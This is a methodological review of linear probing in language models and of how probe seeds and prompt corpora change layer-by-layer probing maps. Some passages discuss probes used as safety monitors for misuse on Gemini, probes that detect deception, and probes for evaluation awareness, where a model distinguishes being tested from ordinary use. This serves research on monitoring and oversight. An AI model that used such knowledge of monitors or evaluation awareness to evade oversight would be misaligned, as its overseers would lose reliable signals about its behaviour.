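# Sources of variance in probing results: probe training seeds, prompt corpora, and how many of each a study needs

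## What a layer-by-layer probing scan measures

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the internal activations of a neural network while the network itself stays fixed. If the probe can predict a property of the input from those activations, such as the sentiment of a sentence or whether a request is harmful, then the activations contain information about that property in an accessible form. In a layer-by-layer scan, researchers train one probe at each layer and report the accuracy at each depth. They use the resulting profile, called a probing map, to argue about where in a language model a property first appears and where it is clearest.

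Even for the same model, the map can change when a researcher retrains the probes with another random seed or builds the set of example texts differently. Anyone who runs or reads a scan therefore needs to know how much of the map would stay the same with a different seed or set of texts.

*Probing Classifiers*, a critical survey by Belinkov (2021), traces the method to two 2015 studies, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, that trained classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings (fixed lists of numbers that represent words). In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) attached linear classifiers to every layer of an image-classification network. They called these classifiers probes and compared them to thermometers that take the temperature in many places at once. In one such network, ResNet-50, a probe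 after the first block of layers misclassified 94% of validation images and a probe after the last block misclassified 31%. Error fell at almost every block in between.

Scans of language models often look less tidy, plausibly because they usually concern a property that the model wasn't trained to output, so the curve need not keep rising to the last layer. Alain and Bengio's probes, by contrast, predicted the same categories that the network was trained to predict, so the last layers had to make those categories easy for a linear classifier to separate.

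### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Activations are the numbers the model computes along the way for a particular text, unlike its weights, which are the same for every text.

In the usual design, the transformer, a layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes something from the vector and adds the result back. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, writes one layer as two additions:

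x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

The attention step brings in information from other tokens, and the feed-forward step processes each token separately. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer adds to the stream, so what it adds stays there unless a later layer removes it, as Elhage and colleagues point out. Neighbouring layers therefore share much of their content.

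A rising accuracy curve shows that a linear classifier can extract the property more easily from later layers. Alain and Bengio warned against reading the rise as a gain in information, because a layer as a whole cannot contain more information about the input than the layer before it. Language models complicate this slightly, since most scans look at one token position, and attention can carry new information into that position from elsewhere in the text.

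### One scan, step by step

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing*, Raimondi and Gabbrielli (2026) ran a scan for a question's level in Bloom's taxonomy. This scheme from education research sorts questions into six levels of cognitive demand, from recalling a fact to creating something new.

Next they built a prompt corpus, a labelled set of texts that represents the property. They combined two educational datasets that already had Bloom labels and kept 188 questions for each of the six levels, 1,128 in all. Because the levels are the same size, a classifier that guesses is right one time in six, which sets the chance level at 16.7%.

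They then ran every question through the model and saved one vector per question and layer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 32 layers, so this produced 36,096 vectors of 4,096 numbers each. They used the vector at the last token because only that vector can depend on the whole question. Other studies average the vectors of all tokens, which is called mean pooling. Examples are *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) and Reblitz-Richardson's *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), a study of how moral concepts emerge during a model's training.

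The fourth step is to divide the texts into a training set, from which the probe learns, and a test set, on which it is scored. A probe's score on its own training texts would be nearly meaningless, because with 4,096 numbers per text and fewer than a thousand training texts, a linear classifier can almost always separate the training set perfectly, even if the labels are random. Raimondi and Gabbrielli used six-fold cross-validation. They cut the corpus into six parts, trained on five, tested on the sixth, and rotated until every question had been tested once. To probe for moral meaning that depends on context, Reblitz-Richardson split 200 sentence pairs into 160 for training and 40 for testing, and averaged the results over four such splits, each with a different seed.

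The probe itself is usually a logistic regression. Take a property with two values and let yᵢ be 1 if text i has the property and 0 if it does not. Let hᵢ be the activation vector of text i at the layer in question. The probe multiplies each entry of hᵢ by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and squeezes the sum into a probability between 0 and 1:

pᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·hᵢ + b)))

Training looks for the weights w and the constant b that make the following quantity as small as possible over the n training texts:

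J(w, b) = −(1/n) Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + (λ/2) ‖w‖²

The first part penalises confident mistakes heavily. If a text has the property and the probe gives it a probability of 0.9, the text adds about 0.1 to the sum before averaging; at a probability of 0.1, it adds 2.3. The second part is L2 regularisation, where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. It discourages the probe from relying heavily on chance patterns in the training texts, which is a real risk when the vector has more entries than there are texts. With six classes instead of two, the probe has six sets of weights and turns six scores into six probabilities, but the loss works the same way.

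Studies fit their probes differently. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) uses a penalty of 10⁻³ and starts every fit from zero weights. Reblitz-Richardson uses no penalty and stops after 50 passes through the training data. Alain and Bengio noted that fitting a linear probe is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a second-best solution. With a penalty above zero, each training set has exactly one best probe. Whether a seed can still change the result depends on how the training procedure approaches that probe.

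Finally, the researcher repeats the fit at every layer and plots test accuracy against depth. In Raimondi and Gabbrielli's scan, probe accuracy was well above chance even at the earliest layers, which they attribute to surface cues in the wording. Accuracy then rose and stayed high through the remaining layers.

### Scores, peaks and onsets

Accuracy is the share of test texts that the probe classifies correctly. For a two-valued property, it requires a cut-off, usually a probability of 0.5. AUROC needs no cut-off. It is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen text with the property above a randomly chosen text without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe can do well on one measure and poorly on the other. Suppose a probe gives two harmful requests probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and two harmless ones 0.7 and 0.6. Every harmful request scores above every harmless one,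 so AUROC is 1. But with a cut-off of 0.5, the probe classifies all four as harmful, so its accuracy is 50%.

Neither number means much without a baseline. Alain and Bengio placed probes in a small, untrained digit-recognition network with random weights, and the probes' error still fell from 8% to 2% across the layers. Random transformations can make a property easier to extract. Belinkov describes several baselines for this reason, including the control tasks of Hewitt and Liang (2019), who trained probes on randomised labels and subtracted the resulting accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels.

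A high score, even against a good baseline, shows only that a probe can decode the property. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a large survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress that the model may never use the information, and that a probe may have learned something that merely correlates with the property, as word frequency does with part of speech. They do consider comparing layers, as a scan does, a proper use of probing.

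Two landmarks usually summarise the map. The peak layer is the layer at which the probe's score is highest. The onset layer is the first layer at which the score reaches a chosen threshold τ:

onset = min{l : A_l ≥ τ}

where A_l is the accuracy at layer l. Raimondi and Gabbrielli set τ at 0.90 and found onsets at layer 2 in a Qwen model, layer 4 in Llama and in a DeepSeek model distilled from it, and layer 11 in Gemma. Reblitz-Richardson sets the threshold at 0.6 for a property with two values, only 0.1 above chance. An onset layer is thus partly a fact about the threshold, and onsets from studies with different thresholds are not comparable.

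The peak has a different weakness because it depends on a single maximum. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026), which covers 49 representations, adds two more cautious summaries: the earliest layer that scores within one standard error of the peak, and the range of adjacent layers that reach at least 95% of peak performance. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* reports a centre of mass, the average layer index weighted by accuracy. This measure uses every layer, but if accuracy is about equally high everywhere, it falls near the middle of the network whatever the property is.

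### Variance, standard deviation and standard error

In another invented example, a researcher trains a probe with five different seeds and gets test accuracies of 82, 82, 84, 86 and 86 percent. The mean is 84. The variance is the sum of the squared distances from the mean, divided by one less than the number of values because the mean is calculated from the same data. Here that is (4 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 4) / 4 = 4. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, here 2 percentage points, and it describes how far a single run typically falls from the mean.

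The standard error describes the uncertainty of the mean. For independent runs, it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, here 2/√5, or about 0.9 points. More runs make it smaller, but it covers only what the researcher varied. Even if five seeds on one corpus agree closely, they give no information about what a second corpus would have shown.

### Two teams, two maps

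Suppose two teams scan the same model for the same property and get different maps. Which of their choices caused the difference?

The teams may have used different probe seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in training a probe. They may have built different prompt corpora, or tested on different items from the same corpus. One team may have run the model at a lower numerical precision. They may also have analysed the results with a different token position or pooling method, regularisation strength, metric, or onset threshold.

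Belinkov writes a probe's performance as a function of the probe, the model, the data used to train the model, and the data used to train and test the probe. The title of a probing map includes only the model. In 2021 he described the effect of the probing dataset as "not well studied". Barez and colleagues now list stability across seeds and data splits among the things a probing study should report. This is a useful standard, but a new split only reshuffles the texts of one corpus, so it doesn't test whether the results hold on a different corpus.

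*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compares six probes for evaluation awareness, a model's internal distinction between being tested and being in ordinary use. The four strongest had their best layers at 23 or 24, with AUROC between 0.794 and 0.829, while the weakest reached 0.642 at layer 71. The study concludes that the earlier layers encode evaluation awareness more distinctly. That may be right, but the results at layers 24 and 71 come from different probes, so the difference in AUROC could be due to the layer or the probe, and these figures alone are not enough to tell which.

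The stability of the best layer matters most when a conclusion depends on its location. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found the highest AUROC at layer 2 in Qwen-2.5-32B and layer 3 in Gemma-3-27B-it, unusually early compared with the other models, and suggested that architecture or training choices shared by the two families might be responsible. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that the best layer of Gemma 3 12B is 46 in the base version and 16 in the instruction-tuned version. If another seed or corpus would move these peaks by as much, there is no difference between the models to explain. A wrong location can also mislead later work, since researchers often use localisation to decide where to intervene, for instance where to add a steering vector that changes the model's behaviour.

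Probes also serve as safety monitors. The model computes its activations anyway, so a probe that checks them for signs of misuse adds very little computation. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their work informed the misuse probes Google has deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, call such probes a standard tool for real-time monitoring, although *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) maintains that deployment problems, including accuracy and overhead, still prevent their wide adoption. For a monitor, uncertainty about the peak layer doesn't matter as long as the probe at the chosen layer works, but that probe's score must hold across training seeds and kinds of prompt. The issue returns with every release because each new model needs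 a newly trained probe.

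## What changes when a probe is retrained with another seed

Retraining with another seed is the stability check that takes the least compute for a probe, because the researcher can reuse the saved activations and repeat only the fit. Studies differ widely in what the seed controls, and therefore in what the check tests.

### What a seed controls

The seed starts a pseudorandom number generator, a program whose output looks random but is always the same for the same seed. In a probing study, it may fix any of these:

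- the starting weights of the probe
- the batch order, meaning the order in which training goes through the texts when it processes them in small groups
- dropout, which switches off randomly chosen inputs at each training step
- the early-stopping split, meaning which texts the researcher holds back to decide when training should end
- subsampling, meaning which texts the researcher draws from a larger pool
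- the train/test split

A new seed can change the starting weights, batch order and dropout, which affect how training proceeds on a given set of texts. It can also change the texts themselves, for example by reshuffling the train/test split. Part of the resulting spread then comes from the choice of texts, so not all of it is training noise. A "mean over five seeds" is hard to interpret unless the report also lists what the seed controlled.

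Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, reviewed 85 articles on neural networks from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of computational linguistics. He considered it safe to try several seeds and keep the best one on validation data, to combine models from different seeds into an ensemble, or to measure how sensitive a method is to its seed. He considered it risky to run everything on one fixed seed, or to compare two methods by varying only the seed. He found 48 articles with risky uses, 24 of each kind.

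A single fixed seed may understate what a method can do, and it doesn't guarantee the same result twice, since some software has given different results on GPUs with the same seed. Bethard objects to comparing methods across seeds because a method has many other settings, so varying the seed alone samples only "a small biased slice" of what the method can produce. He was writing about neural networks in general, including large pretrained ones that are known to be sensitive to their seeds. A linear probe is much simpler, and for some linear probes the starting weights and batch order should make no difference.

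### Why starting weights and batch order should not matter

Take the logistic regression loss J(w, b) from the description of a scan, with a penalty λ above zero. Its slope with respect to the weights is

∂J/∂w = (1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ) hᵢ + λw

Now change the weights in some direction u and the constant by some amount c. The curvature of the loss along that change is

(1/n) Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)(u·hᵢ + c)² + λ‖u‖²

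Every term is a square times a positive number, so the curvature is never negative. Because of the penalty, it can be zero only if u is zero, and then c must be zero as well. The loss therefore curves upwards in every direction, so it is strictly convex. It cannot have two separate minima, because the loss halfway between them would be lower than at either one. As long as the training set contains texts of both classes, there is exactly one minimum, and every training run that reaches it ends with the same probe. Batch order doesn't change this minimum, because J is an average over all the training texts.

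Training has to reach the minimum of the loss. A small batch gives a noisy estimate of the slope, so with a constant step size the weights keep moving around the minimum. Researchers can avoid this by shrinking the steps over time or by using all the texts at every step. The default logistic regression solver in scikit-learn, a widely used software library, starts from zero weights and uses no random numbers, so the seed does not affect the fit.

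Fitting the probe twice on the same texts from different starting weights is also a way to check other training code. If the penalty is above zero and the two test accuracies differ noticeably, training stopped too soon. Averaging over more seeds would then only hide an error that longer training could remove.

Some probes involve no iterative training. A difference-of-means probe averages the activations of the texts with the property, averages those of the texts without it, and uses the difference as its weights:

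w = mean(hᵢ where yᵢ = 1) − mean(hᵢ where yᵢ = 0)

A probe computed directly from class means has no training seed, so the same texts always give the same probe. Such a probe can be nearly as accurate as a trained one. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) probed language models for whether an answer is factually correct. They reduced the activations to eight dimensions that vary closely with the labels, then classified each answer by the nearer class mean. Across nine models, this method came within about 0.02 AUROC of a trained linear probe, and with 400 labelled examples from Qwen2-7B, it did slightly better (0.907 against 0.894). Without the reduction, the difference of means scored about 0.06 lower on average. These results concern only factual correctness, and a property that separates less neatly into two clusters might need a trained probe.

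### When seeds matter again

The argument needs a penalty, a finished training run and a linear probe. Many published probes lack at least one of these.

The penalty can remove disagreement between seeds, as an invented example shows. Suppose activations have only two entries, and the two training texts are (1, 0), which has the property, and (−1, 0), which does not. The second entry is always zero in training, so the data contribute nothing to the second weight's gradient. Without a penalty, that weight keeps its starting value, say +0.5 with one seed and −0.5 with another. Both probes learn a first weight of 2 and classify the training texts perfectly. On a similar test text, (2, 0.1), their scores are 4.05 and 3.95, so they predict the same class. On an unfamiliar text, (0.2, 3), their scores are 1.9 and −1.1, so they predict different classes. With a penalty and enough training, the second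 weight shrinks to zero for both seeds, and the probes agree on both texts.

Real activations have many such directions. Raimondi and Gabbrielli's scan of question difficulty had 940 training questions in each fold and 4,096 numbers per vector, so there are at least 3,156 independent directions in which the training questions have no component. Starting from zero weights also solves the problem, because plain gradient descent then never leaves the directions that the training texts span.

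Without a penalty, the training loss has no minimum when a linear classifier can separate the training texts perfectly, as it usually can in a scan of this size. Doubling the weights and the constant of a separating probe lowers the loss. For example, if the probe gave a text's correct class a probability of 0.9, doubling raises it to 0.988, and the text's contribution to the loss falls from about 0.105 to 0.012. The loss keeps falling towards zero as the weights grow. Plain gradient descent eventually approaches a single direction, the one that separates the classes by the widest margin, but so slowly that training normally stops long before. The result then depends on the starting weights, the step size and the number of steps. This applies to Reblitz-Richardson's probes of moral concepts, which were trained with no penalty and stopped after 50 passes.

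Even with a penalty, a probe can keep part of its starting weights if training stops early. In a direction that the training texts don't constrain, each step of plain gradient descent multiplies the weight by (1 − ηλ), where η is the step size and λ is the penalty strength. For example, if λ is 0.001 and η is 0.1, shrinking a starting weight to 1% of its value takes about 46,000 steps.

A probe fitted without any randomness can perform worse than one that depends on a seed. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict how reliable a language model's answers are. They scored the probes with the prediction-rejection ratio, which is 1 for a perfect ranking of the answers and 0 for a random one. With 1,800 training examples, a linear regression fitted by gradient descent scored 0.52 on data like its training data. Fitting the regression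 with an exact formula, which uses no seed, gave 0.39 without a penalty and 0.44 with one. When they tested the probes on a different task from the training task, the scores were 0.26, 0.05 and 0.11, in the same order. Gradient descent plausibly stopped before it had fitted all the noise in the training set, so stopping early may have helped the probe even though it also lets the seed affect the result.

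Non-linear probes are not guaranteed to reach the same solution when retrained with another seed. The loss of a probe with a hidden layer can have many minima of different quality, and the starting weights help determine which one training reaches. Training longer doesn't fix this, so the only way to measure the effect is to train with several seeds.

### One hundred seeds per probe on Gemini

In their study of misuse probes for Gemini, Kramár and colleagues trained each probe architecture with 100 seeds, an unusually large number, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training, validation and test sets stayed fixed, and every training step used all 3,175 training examples, so there was no batch order to vary. Only the starting weights changed, so differences between seeds reflect training randomness alone. For each architecture, they then selected the seed with the lowest validation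 loss.

Their loss is a weighted average of error rates, with false alarms on ordinary traffic weighted ten times as heavily as missed attacks. A loss of 0.064 is a weighted error of 6.4%. The table shows some of their results. The "middle seed" is the one with the median validation loss.

| Probe | Test loss, middle seed | Test loss, seed selected on validation data | Test loss, best possible seed |
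|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean-pooled | 0.064 | 0.062 | 0.061 |
| Linear, running maximum | 0.084 | 0.086 | 0.047 |
| Attention | 0.038 | 0.035 | 0.018 |
| Rolling attention, 10 heads | 0.027 | 0.026 | 0.022 |
| Rolling attention, 20 heads, maximum per head | 0.076 | 0.045 | 0.022 |

The mean-pooled linear probe's loss hardly varied between seeds, with the best of 100 only 0.003 below the median. If losses were normally distributed over seeds, the best of 100 would be about 2.5 standard deviations below the median, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.001. The attention probes, which pass the activations through a small non-linear network and learn how much weight to give each token, varied far more. For the 20-head version in the last row, the same rough conversion gives a standard deviation of about 0.02.

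A linear probe trained to convergence with a weight penalty should come out the same with any seed. But Kramár and colleagues trained for 1,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.0001 and a weight decay of 0.003. In common implementations of their optimiser, each step shrinks the weights by the product of those two numbers, for a total of about 0.03% over the run. The penalty was therefore much too weak to make probes with different starting weights end up alike, and any agreement between seeds came from the data.

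The linear probe with the running maximum varies more across seeds than the mean-pooled probe, which is surprising because Kramár and colleagues train both in exactly the same way. The probes differ only at test time, when the average over tokens is replaced with the highest value of a moving average. This change increases the gap between the middle seed and the best seed from 0.003 to 0.037, probably because small differences between the weights largely cancel when the probe averages over a whole text, whereas a maximum depends on a few extreme tokens. The stability of a linear probe across seeds therefore depends partly on how it combines its token scores.

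Selecting a seed helped only modestly. Across architectures, the selected seed's test loss was lower than the median seed's by a median of 0.003 and a mean of 0.008. For the running-maximum probe, selection slightly increased the loss. The seed with the lowest test loss was often much better than the selected one, but identifying it requires the test data, and its lead may partly reflect luck with a finite set of test examples. Architecture mattered much more than seed selection. The median seed of the best architecture had a test loss of 0.027, compared with 0.064 for the mean-pooled linear probe, a difference about twelve times the median gain from selecting a seed.

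To compare architectures, Kramár and colleagues repeatedly resampled their 100 seeds, picked the seed that did best on validation for each architecture, and counted how often one architecture beat the other on test loss. The 10-head rolling attention probe beat the mean-pooled linear probe every time. It beat a probe designed by AlphaEvolve, an automated search system, only 51% of the time, so this comparison gives no reason to prefer either. Comparing the best version of each method avoids part of Bethard's objection. But the procedure still treats the training corpus as fixed, so the results only cover probes trained on these 3,175 examples.

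Kramár and colleagues also ran 100 seeds per dataset on an open model, Gemma 2 9B. The linear probe was the most sensitive to its seed: its best seed beat its median seed by 0.014 AUROC, compared with 0.007 for a standard attention probe. This probably supports the convexity argument, even though the linear probe varied most, because the probe had probably not converged and starting weights should matter in an unconverged probe. Its median AUROC was only 0.814, while a logistic regression from earlier work reached 0.944 on the same datasets. They attribute the low score to training settings that they had tuned for much larger probes.

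The Gemini probes all read the same layer, halfway through the model, so the study measures how much a score varies with the seed but not whether the peak of a layer-by-layer scan would move too.

Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SPANUQ* that variance over seeds mainly captures initialisation noise. For their non-linear probe, which has about 25 million parameters and marks uncertain passages in a model's answer, they instead report the spread over 24 to 28 combinations of training and design settings per model. For Qwen3-14B, AUROC on the development set ranged from 0.897 to 0.941. This approach is close to what Bethard recommends for comparing methods, and it is more informative than varying seeds about whether the design works in general. But it cannot isolate training randomness, and convexity gives no reason to assume that initialisation noise is small for a probe of this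 size trained with early stopping. Measuring that noise would require changing only the seed and keeping the settings, training texts and test texts fixed, as in the Gemini study.

### Seeds matter more on unfamiliar data

In the two-entry example, the seeds agreed on a familiar text and disagreed on an unfamiliar one, and something similar seems to happen with real probes. Stacey and colleagues built ProbeDrift, an evaluation framework that tests probes on data increasingly unlike their training data, with the number of training examples fixed at 1,800. They repeated part of the evaluation with five seeds on Llama-3.1-8B, using a non-linear probe with four layers.

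One set of results tests the probe on SciQ, a dataset of science questions. In the familiar setting, the probe was trained on other SciQ questions. Under a moderate shift, it was trained on a mixture of nine other datasets, and under the largest shift in the five-seed runs, it was trained only on summarisation data. The table gives the mean prediction-rejection ratio over the five seeds, with the standard deviation after the ± sign.

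| Probe and test data | Familiar data | Moderate shift | Largest shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer, SciQ | 0.62 ± 0.03 | 0.51 ± 0.07 | 0.29 ± 0.10 |
| Last layer, SciQ | 0.57 ± 0.03 | 0.08 ± 0.12 | −0.02 ± 0.18 |
| Middle layer, average of three datasets | 0.58 ± 0.01 | 0.31 ± 0.03 | 0.22 ± 0.05 |

On SciQ, the standard deviation more than triples for the middle layer and grows sixfold for the last layer. A researcher who compared seeds only on familiar data would have concluded that both probes were stable.

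Stacey and colleagues cite the smaller spread in the bottom row as support for their main results, which use a single seed. This is reasonable for the averages, but a single-seed result for one dataset is no less uncertain. Averaging three independent results, each with a standard deviation of 0.10, would by itself reduce the standard deviation to about 0.06, so the reported 0.05 is roughly what one would expect if every dataset were as noisy as SciQ.

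The choice of seed can greatly change the measured gap between layers. With the single seed used for the main results, the middle layer scored 0.35 on SciQ under the largest shift and the last layer scored −0.33, a gap of 0.68. Averaged over five seeds, the gap was 0.31. The middle layer still scored clearly higher, so the conclusion holds, but the single seed made the gap look more than twice as large.

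These figures are an imperfect measure of seed variance for linear probes. The probe is non-linear, so it has no unique solution even on familiar data. Stacey and colleagues also do not specify whether their seed fixes only the starting weights and batch order, or also which 1,800 examples the probe trains on.

Cho and colleagues specify that their three seeds set the train/test split, the assignment of questions to cross-validation folds, and the sampling of generated text for a comparison method. Their probe is a logistic regression with an L2 penalty, so starting weights should have practically no effect, and the spread must come almost entirely from which questions the probe was trained and tested on. When the probe stayed within one domain, the standard deviation of its AUROC was below 0.01. When they trained it on one dataset and tested it on another, the standard deviation was about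 0.20 for two models, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B. Three seeds give only a rough estimate of that figure, but the small number of seeds is unlikely to explain a twentyfold difference.

Cho and colleagues suggest a mismatch between those models and the datasets, but their other results point to a more specific explanation. A probe they trained on TruthfulQA, a dataset of common misconceptions, had weights almost at right angles to those of a probe trained on HaluEval, although each worked well on its own data. If the learned direction is nearly at right angles to the one useful for a new dataset, the transfer score depends on a small component that the training data barely constrain. A slightly different set of training questions can then change that component's size or even its sign. Mistral-7B's average AUROC on three other datasets was 0.39, which is worse than chance, so a shift of one standard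 deviation would be enough to turn a probe that ranks answers backwards into one that ranks them somewhat correctly.

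## What changes when the prompt corpus changes

In Cho and colleagues' experiments, the seed determined which questions a probe trained on, but all questions within a domain came from the same source. Researchers who build a new prompt corpus usually change much more. They may choose another topic, phrase the texts differently, add an instruction before them, or label them by another rule. These changes can have very different effects on a probe, though people call them all "changing the data".

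### Four kinds of change

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) probes four Llama and Gemma models for whether a statement is true. Its simplest corpus contains 1,594 sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France." The table shows how to turn this corpus into a different one.

| Change | New text | Possible effect on the probe |
|---|---|---|
| New examples from the same source | "The city of Lyon is in France." | Little, unless the new cities are much more obscure |
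| New topic or template | "37 + 15 = 52." or "The city of Paris is not in Australia." | The model must calculate, or true statements now pair a city with the wrong country |
| New instruction around the text | "Is the following correct? The city of Paris is in France. Answer:" | The last token now belongs to a question about the statement |
| New meaning of the label | "The city of Paris is in France", produced under an instruction to lie | A true sentence can now count as dishonest |

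Drawing new examples from the same source can change a probe's score, because the examples in a source are rarely equally difficult. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Response Uncertainty and Probe Modeling*, asked language models the same question about 20 times, such as what year a historical figure died. They sorted the items by how much the answers varied and trained a separate probe on each stretch of the sorted list. Probes did better where the answers varied less. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rank correlation between variability and probe score lay between −0.71 and −0.99 on all six datasets. The stretches overlapped, so these correlations look stronger than they would with independent samples. Still, a researcher who fills one corpus with famous people and another with obscure ones will get different scores from the same source.

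A new template can reverse a probe's ranking in early layers and hardly affect it in later ones. At layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probe that Poulis and colleagues trained on the plain city sentences was almost perfect on sentences of that kind. On negated sentences, its AUROC was close to 0, so it ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. In these layers, the direction that separates true from false statements mostly reverses when the sentence contains "not". By the middle layers, the same probing test gave good results on negated sentences.

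Adding an instruction to the prompt also changed the probes, even though the statement and its label stayed the same. For simple factual statements, the weights of a probe trained with the question "Is the following correct?" were almost at right angles to those of a probe trained without it. Probes trained under differently worded instructions were closely aligned with each other, so asking for a judgement seems to matter more than how the question is phrased. An instruction also helped a probe trained on two-step arithmetic classify factual statements at layer 25, where it did poorly without one and reached an average AUROC of 0.96 with one.

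When the meaning of the label changes, identical texts can need opposite labels. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) introduces a corpus in which the prompt asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. A true statement then violates the user's request, and the paper labels it as the lie. A probe for factual truth and a probe for honesty towards the user should disagree on this corpus, however well each works.

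### When the wording gives the label away

A surface cue is a feature of the wording that predicts the label but isn't the property the researcher wants to study. If every harmful request in a corpus contains the word "hack" and no harmless one does, a probe can classify the requests by detecting that word alone. It will score well on that corpus, probably from the first layers on, but fail on a corpus without the cue.

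Researchers can measure such cues by training a classifier on the text alone, without the model's activations. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) did this for the true/false datasets that Marks and Tegmark published in 2023, using counts of short character and word sequences. The text classifier was near chance on most of the datasets but reached 97% to 99% accuracy on two that compare numbers, so a high probe score on those two is weak evidence that the model represents truth. Transfer gave better evidence, because a text classifier trained on the number comparisons was only 49% accurate on Spanish–English translations, while the published probes reached 97% on the same test.

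The problem is common in safety data. Wu and Wei trained classifiers on the words in 14 public safety datasets, ignoring word order, and got AUROCs between 0.70 and 1.00. They built their own datasets from minimal pairs, two texts that share every word except those that decide the label. For example, "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" is true, and the same sentence with "Marine Corps" is false. Some cues remain even in minimal pairs. Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote their pairs of harmful and harmless requests while a program tracked words that kept appearing on one side only. Pairs with "never" only in the harmful request still outnumbered pairs with it only in the harmless one by 13,896. An editing pass reduced the excess to 7,377, out of more than 500,000 pairs.

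Removing a cue can lower the score on the original corpus and raise it elsewhere. In Bhandari, M R and colleagues' *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026), the probe detects whether a model's own answer to a quiz question is correct. Correct answers may differ from wrong ones in length or style, so the researchers appended the word "True" or "False" to each answer and labelled whether that word was right. They balanced the four combinations of answer correctness and appended word so that length and style could no longer predict the label. All probes were trained on TriviaQA. The table gives their AUROCs for Llama-3.2-3B.

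| Test data | Usual labels | Balanced labels |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.752 | 0.687 |
| HaluEval | 0.694 | 0.710 |
| PopQA | 0.642 | 0.678 |

Across three models, the balanced labels gave better transfer in five of six cases. The two methods also read activations at different tokens, so the labels may not explain all of the improvement. Both methods used non-linear probes, but the same reasoning applies to linear ones. The one exception, Qwen-2.5-3b on PopQA, may involve an unintended change in what the labels meant. PopQA questions involve obscure and ambiguous names, and the models often replied with requests for clarification instead of answers. The automatic marking counted these replies as wrong, so the "incorrect" label on PopQA also included questions the models had not answered.

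### Changing the training texts or the test texts

In an ordinary scan, a new corpus supplies both the training set and the test set. If the score falls, the probe may have learned a worse direction, or the new test texts may be harder. To find out which, a researcher has to change one set at a time.

Testing one probe on different texts shows how widely it works. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, applied one deception probe to ten test datasets. Its AUROC ranged from 0.374 to 0.984, with a mean of 0.689 and a standard deviation of 0.165. The probe stayed the same, so the whole spread comes from the test data and how well they match the training data.

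A lower score on new test texts does not have to mean that the model represents the property less well. Garg demonstrated this with small transformers that estimate an overall effect from the results of several simulated studies, a task for which the best possible prediction is computable. On shifted data, a probe explained 40% of the variation in its target instead of 64%. But the best possible prediction from the input also fell, from 82% to 47%. Garg therefore rescales the score:

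share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the performance a simple baseline reaches using part of the input, and the ceiling is the best performance possible with the full input. The probe recovered 78% of the gap between them before the shift and 82% after it, so the new data were less informative and the probe had not become worse. For natural text, the floor is easy to estimate, but the ceiling is usually unknown.

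Keeping the test texts fixed while changing the training texts shows how much the learned direction depends on the training corpus. Natarajan and colleagues did this on a large scale.

### Two thousand deception probes

Their training data presents each simple factual statement as the model's response twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive. A linear probe, a logistic regression with an L2 penalty, learns to use the activations at the response tokens to predict which instruction came before the statement.

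Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma 2 9B and varied four things:

- the instruction pair, for which they wrote 57 versions. Of these, 16 target a particular form of deception, such as white lies or forgery, 7 are controls such as joking, and 34 phrase the general contrast between honesty and dishonesty in different ways
- the fact dataset, either an existing collection or one of 11 new ones with other kinds of statement, including causal chains, negations and numerical facts
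- the tokens whose activations they average, for example the first five or all except the last five
- the layer, which was 20, 25 or 31

They tested every probe on the same 150 responses, 50 from each of three deception datasets. The shares below come from an analysis of variance, which divides the total variation in scores among the factors. They then repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B.

| Factor | Share of variance in AUROC, Gemma 2 9B | Share of variance in AUROC, Llama 3.3 70B |
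|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Fact dataset | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Token selection | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Remainder | 23.6% | 18.4% |

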